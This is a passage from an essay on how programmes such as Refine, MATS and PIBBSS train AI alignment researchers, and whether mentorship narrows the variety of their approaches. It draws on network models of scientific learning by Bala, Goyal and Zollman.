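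He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could cope with working alone, had ideas of their own and could admit mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one.

His last explanation concerned the teaching. He wished he had set explicit exercises, had participants look for flaws in models of alignment early on, and given them a broad survey of existing research. Because they lacked a detailed model at the start, he had spent much of his time as a mentor translating their ideas into forms relevant to alignment. This explanation is in tension with his diagnosis, because a survey of every school still teaches newcomers what alignment researchers regard as the subject, even if it is less likely than an apprenticeship to instil one school's view. A mentor who translates unfamiliar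 ideas into terms that fit the subject teaches them this too.

The score itself is very weak evidence. If each participant had a chance q of leaving with a radically new agenda, the chance that none of the five would is

(1 − q)⁵

With q at 45 per cent this comes to 5 per cent, so the result is evidence against the hope that Refine would succeed with about half its participants, but only weak evidence against much lower success rates. If ordinary mentorship produces such a researcher once in a hundred tries and Refine raised that rate tenfold, Refine would still have had a 59 per cent chance of producing none. Nobody knows the ordinary rate, because Refine had no comparison group and Shimi knew of no figures for other programmes.

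Three months may also be too short to tell, since Alex Turner did not break with the approaches he had deferred to until he was finishing his doctorate. Shimi was also the one who judged whether an agenda was radically different. People with different training may disagree about which differences are large, just as novices and experts sorted physics problems into different piles.

### Shimi's doubts about the goal

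Shimi decided not to run Refine again, partly because of the low score and partly because he had come to distrust the goal of creating new researchers with new agendas. Somebody has to find out what would solve alignment and what kind of person could do it, and he thought training programmes leave these questions to the next generation. That might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own, but he led a team at Conjecture that worked on these questions. He also thought he was worse at running programmes than nearly everyone else who ran them.

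His argument is about how he should spend his own time, so it doesn't show that mentors leave newcomers' framings alone, or that the field has enough variety. He still wanted other people to train researchers, and he praised a programme that worked in almost the opposite way.

### MATS and the mentor's agenda

MATS has placed newcomers with established alignment researchers since late 2021. Shimi called this the accelerated PhD model, and MATS's *Winter 2026* page compares applying to the programme with applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants choose among "streams", each with one or more mentors and a research agenda.

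Mentors differ in how much choice they give fellows over their projects. One tells applicants on MATS's website that they will work in small teams on a project from a predefined list. According to a post from January 2026, however, most fellows do an independent project, usually defined with their mentor in the first weeks. MATS also assigns each fellow a research manager, who helps with plans and stalled projects. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, when MATS expects them to be highly autonomous. Even so, in the summer of 2023, 61 per cent of participants told MATS that at least half the programme's value had come from their mentor.

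Applicants rank streams, mentors rank applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to match them. Fellows may therefore share their mentors' views from the start.

Because each stream follows its mentors' interests, the programme's variety depends on which mentors the organisers accept. After the winter of 2023–24, MATS decided that interpretability made up too much of its research and planned to reduce that share. It also planned to set up an advisory board to help choose mentors.

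### The open letter and the reply

In 2023 a software engineer wrote an open letter urging the organisers of MATS to teach more philosophy of science. He argued that university students mostly learn it by "osmosis" from their advisers, which is unreliable even over several years and hopeless over a few months. Polanyi thought apprentices could learn the rules of a science only in this way. The engineer wanted seminars instead, because independent alignment researchers have no accepted paradigm and often no experiments that would reveal their mistakes. He found almost nothing on how to do research in the last cohort's seminars, apart from a session on technical writing and a debate about how much to invest in interpretability.

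He did not share Shimi's wish for many more approaches. He thought alignment researchers had limited time and money, so they should develop five to seven at most and apply several of them together.

The MATS organisers replied that they had run workshops on research strategy the previous winter, with separate staff who gave participants one-to-one advice. They said they were planning more, including some on originality. They described a "T-model" of research, in which a person reads broadly, then investigates one question in depth, and also learns ways to come up with original ideas. But MATS did not aim to maximise originality, and it gave mentors the final say over projects and how they taught. One commenter thought the letter should have gone to the mentors because they had this authority.

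Another participant said that beginners often took their projects from Neel Nanda's list of open problems in interpretability, mainly to build their skills. Such a list probably plays the same role in interpretability as end-of-chapter exercises do in physics. A different critic of the letter defended time spent on programming, because quick experiments make it harder to stay wrong. If that is right, a student who runs a good experiment under a narrow mentor may notice more of the mentor's mistakes than a student who attends a seminar but runs no experiment.

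The engineer also suggested talks on ethical naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts that scientists can study. The organisers doubted that most participants needed them. The talks would widen the students' choice if the lecturer presented naturalism as one position among several, but a lecturer who treated it as the basis for alignment research would pass on his own framing. Seminars on method aren't neutral either, though students can probably challenge them more easily than the assumptions a mentor leaves unstated.

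### MATS in 2026

MATS has since grown, and on its *Summer 2026* page it announced its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It then held its first autumn programme, which lasted ten weeks, as part of a move to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). Applicants for the round starting in January 2027 could choose among seven tracks, including theory, empirical research, policy, systems security and biosecurity.

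MATS reports that 75 per cent of participants from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. They have produced more than 215 publications, with over 17,000 citations in total. According to MATS, about a tenth had founded or co-founded a safety organisation or research team by the beginning of 2026, so a good number went on to set directions for others.

An outside count gives a similar figure for employment. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 alumni and current participants from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and estimated that about 80 per cent of the alumni were still working in AI safety. He included only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and he judged quickly, without a formal definition, whether each person's job counted as AI safety work. He also could not tell how many would have entered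 the field anyway.

MATS clearly trains people whom the field wants to employ and whose work other researchers cite, but these figures don't measure whether it also makes them think alike. Any fellow who stays in the field counts as a success, whether they extend a mentor's agenda or overturn it, while Shimi would have counted only those who overturn it. Nobody seems to have scored MATS's alumni by his measure, so Refine's zero can't be compared with MATS's 75 per cent.

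### PIBBSS and people from other fields

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers who have already trained in another field. Its first fellowship, in 2022, paired 20 fellows with 14 alignment mentors. Most fellows came from philosophy, neuroscience, physics and biology. In Fleck's terms, they already belonged to one thought collective and were joining another.

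Before the first fellowship began, the organisers ran a six-week reading group on the risks from AI. The fellows therefore did not choose their problem freely, and they learned what alignment researchers worry about before they contributed anything from their own fields. But unlike most newcomers, they could compare what they learned with exemplars from another field.

Some of the projects would have been hard to imagine without that earlier training. In 2023 Matthew Lutz, who had studied collective behaviour in army ants, tested whether groups of language models show abilities that single models lack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked out how courts could use liability for damage to make AI developers more careful. Other attempts to transfer ideas worked less well. One fellow told PIBBSS's organisers that methods from computational neuroscience don't apply directly to interpretability,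 and that some may not be useful there at all.

Fellows sometimes had trouble satisfying both of their fields. PIBBSS's organisers suspected that academic incentives led the 2022 cohort to aim for papers, although forum posts would have reached alignment researchers sooner. The organisers judged that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. The programme had attracted few people from legal theory, political theory or similar subjects. Shimi noticed this too, and thought every training programme he knew had trouble recruiting from the fields most unlike alignment.

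In 2023 PIBBSS came closer to training people without a mentor's framing. It accepted 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and let a handful of fellows pursue their own research without a mentor. The organisers thought this had essentially worked and could ease the shortage of mentors. They had allowed it only for people whose proposals excited them and who had shown they could work independently, so the result is little evidence of how beginners would do. It suggests that some people with solid training elsewhere can do without a mentor, a more modest aim than Shimi's.

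By 2024 more of the projects dealt with current machine-learning systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. He found that some of these features, which researchers often treat as independent, are active together far more often than independence would predict. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least seven out of ten. Still, PIBBSS planned to balance technical and theoretical work better. Outsiders may drift towards whatever the field is already doing, though in this case they may also have preferred problems on which an experiment could prove them wrong.

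The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship has kept its old name. After a summer programme in London, the fellowship opened its first winter programme in Cape Town in November 2026, with about 20 places. Each fellow works closely with a mentor. PIBBSS (2026) still invited applications from linguists, ecologists and humanities scholars, and reported more than 73 alumni in government, AI laboratories, universities and independent research.

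### Why a group might need variety

Shimi wanted variety because he thought no existing approach would solve alignment. A more general argument, based on mathematical models of how people learn from one another's results, is that a group can need variety even when one of its existing options is right.

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published an influential version in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998). Each person in their model repeatedly chooses between options whose quality is uncertain. She sees her own results and those of certain other people, called her neighbours, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. The philosopher Kevin Zollman later used the model to study scientific communities, most notably in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

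Suppose four doctors have an old drug that they know cures half of all patients. A new drug cures either 60 per cent or 40 per cent, and they don't know which. In each round, every doctor treats ten patients with the drug she thinks is better. If she sees the results for n patients who took the new drug, k of whom recovered, she updates her odds that it is the better one:

new odds = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^(2k − n)

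Every cure with the new drug multiplies the odds by 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5. Results with the old drug don't change the odds, because she already knows how well it works.

Suppose the four doctors, North, East, South and West, each start out 60 per cent confident (odds of 1.5) that the new drug is better, and that it is. In the first round, North is unlucky and cures two of her ten patients, while East and South cure six each and West cures five. How each doctor's confidence changes depends on whose results they see.

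| Whose results each doctor sees | North | East | South | West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Her own and North's | 12% | 23% | 23% | 12% |
| Her own and those of her two neighbours in a ring | 23% | 40% | 88% | 23% |

When all four see every result, they have 19 cures and 21 failures. Their odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, so they all go back to the old drug. They will get no more results for the new one and will never find out that they were wrong. This takes only ordinary bad luck, since a drug that cures 60 per cent of patients will cure 19 or fewer out of 40 about 7 per cent of the time.

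If everyone watches North, her ten patients are enough to mislead the whole group, because her failures outweigh the good results that East and South each had. Bala and Goyal called people in her position a royal family, and showed that even a very large group can settle on the worse option when everyone watches the same few people. The doctors all make the same mistake because they all see the same unlucky sample. They give North's results exactly the weight that probability theory requires, without deferring to her or admiring her.

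In the ring, South doesn't see North's results and carries on with the new drug. If every later test gives the expected six cures in ten, East returns to the new drug after one more round, West after two and North after three. But when nobody is unlucky, doctors in a ring learn more slowly. If all four had cured six patients in the first round, they would have become 97 per cent confident by seeing everyone's results but only 94 per cent confident in a ring, and the difference would be greater in a larger group.

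Zollman found the same pattern in simulations. Groups arranged in a ring took longer to agree than groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results, but they settled on the better option more often. Adding one person whom everyone watched made a ring less reliable. Fully connected groups did worse still, so having one person whom everyone watches is a smaller danger than having everyone stop testing an option at the same time.

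In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied this to stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach samples. His staining method was poorly suited to showing the bacterium that Marshall and Warren later found. Many researchers read his study and stopped looking for bacteria. This may explain, without any appeal to habits of thought, some of the resistance Marshall met.

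Strong opinions can protect a group much as sparse connections can. Zollman found that people who see all the results can still do well if they start out firmly convinced of different options, because they take longer to abandon those options. This resembles Kuhn's defence of narrow training, provided that people are narrowly trained in different ways. Groups with both strong opinions and sparse connections did badly because they stayed divided for too long. MATS may therefore be better for variety than Shimi's diagnosis suggests. A fellow may inherit one mentor's commitments, but with about a hundred mentors, the cohort need not share them.

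### When the models apply

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tests how far Zollman's result extends. They varied group size, the number of trials per round and the difference between the options. Sparse connections helped only when the problem was hard, meaning few people, few trials or a very small difference between the options. On easier problems, groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results were just as reliable and reached the answer sooner.

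The four doctors illustrate why. If each treated 100 patients per round instead of ten, the chance that their combined results would turn them against the better drug in the first round would fall from about 7 per cent to far below one in ten thousand. Since there would be almost no unlucky samples to keep from spreading, cutting connections to form a ring would only slow the doctors down.

Alignment is hard in the everyday sense, but that alone doesn't mean Zollman's result applies to it. The models assume trials whose results everyone can read, even if those results are noisy. Interpretability researchers come fairly close to this when they compare two methods on the same task. They also face the danger shown in the models, since a few widely read failures could lead everyone to abandon a method too early. Several teams independently got disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which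 makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

The doctors in the models all agree on whether a patient has recovered. In conceptual research, it is often unclear what a trial would be, and rival schools may disagree about whether one has succeeded. Without that agreement, the update rule has no value of k to use. Seeing fewer of one another's papers might still keep rival schools' opinions apart, but the models give no reason to expect the better opinion to win eventually.

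The doctors in Bala and Goyal's model also know from the beginning which two drugs they can choose between. A sparse network can stop them from abandoning the better drug too soon, but none of them can invent a third, whereas Shimi hoped the participants in Refine would come up with new options.
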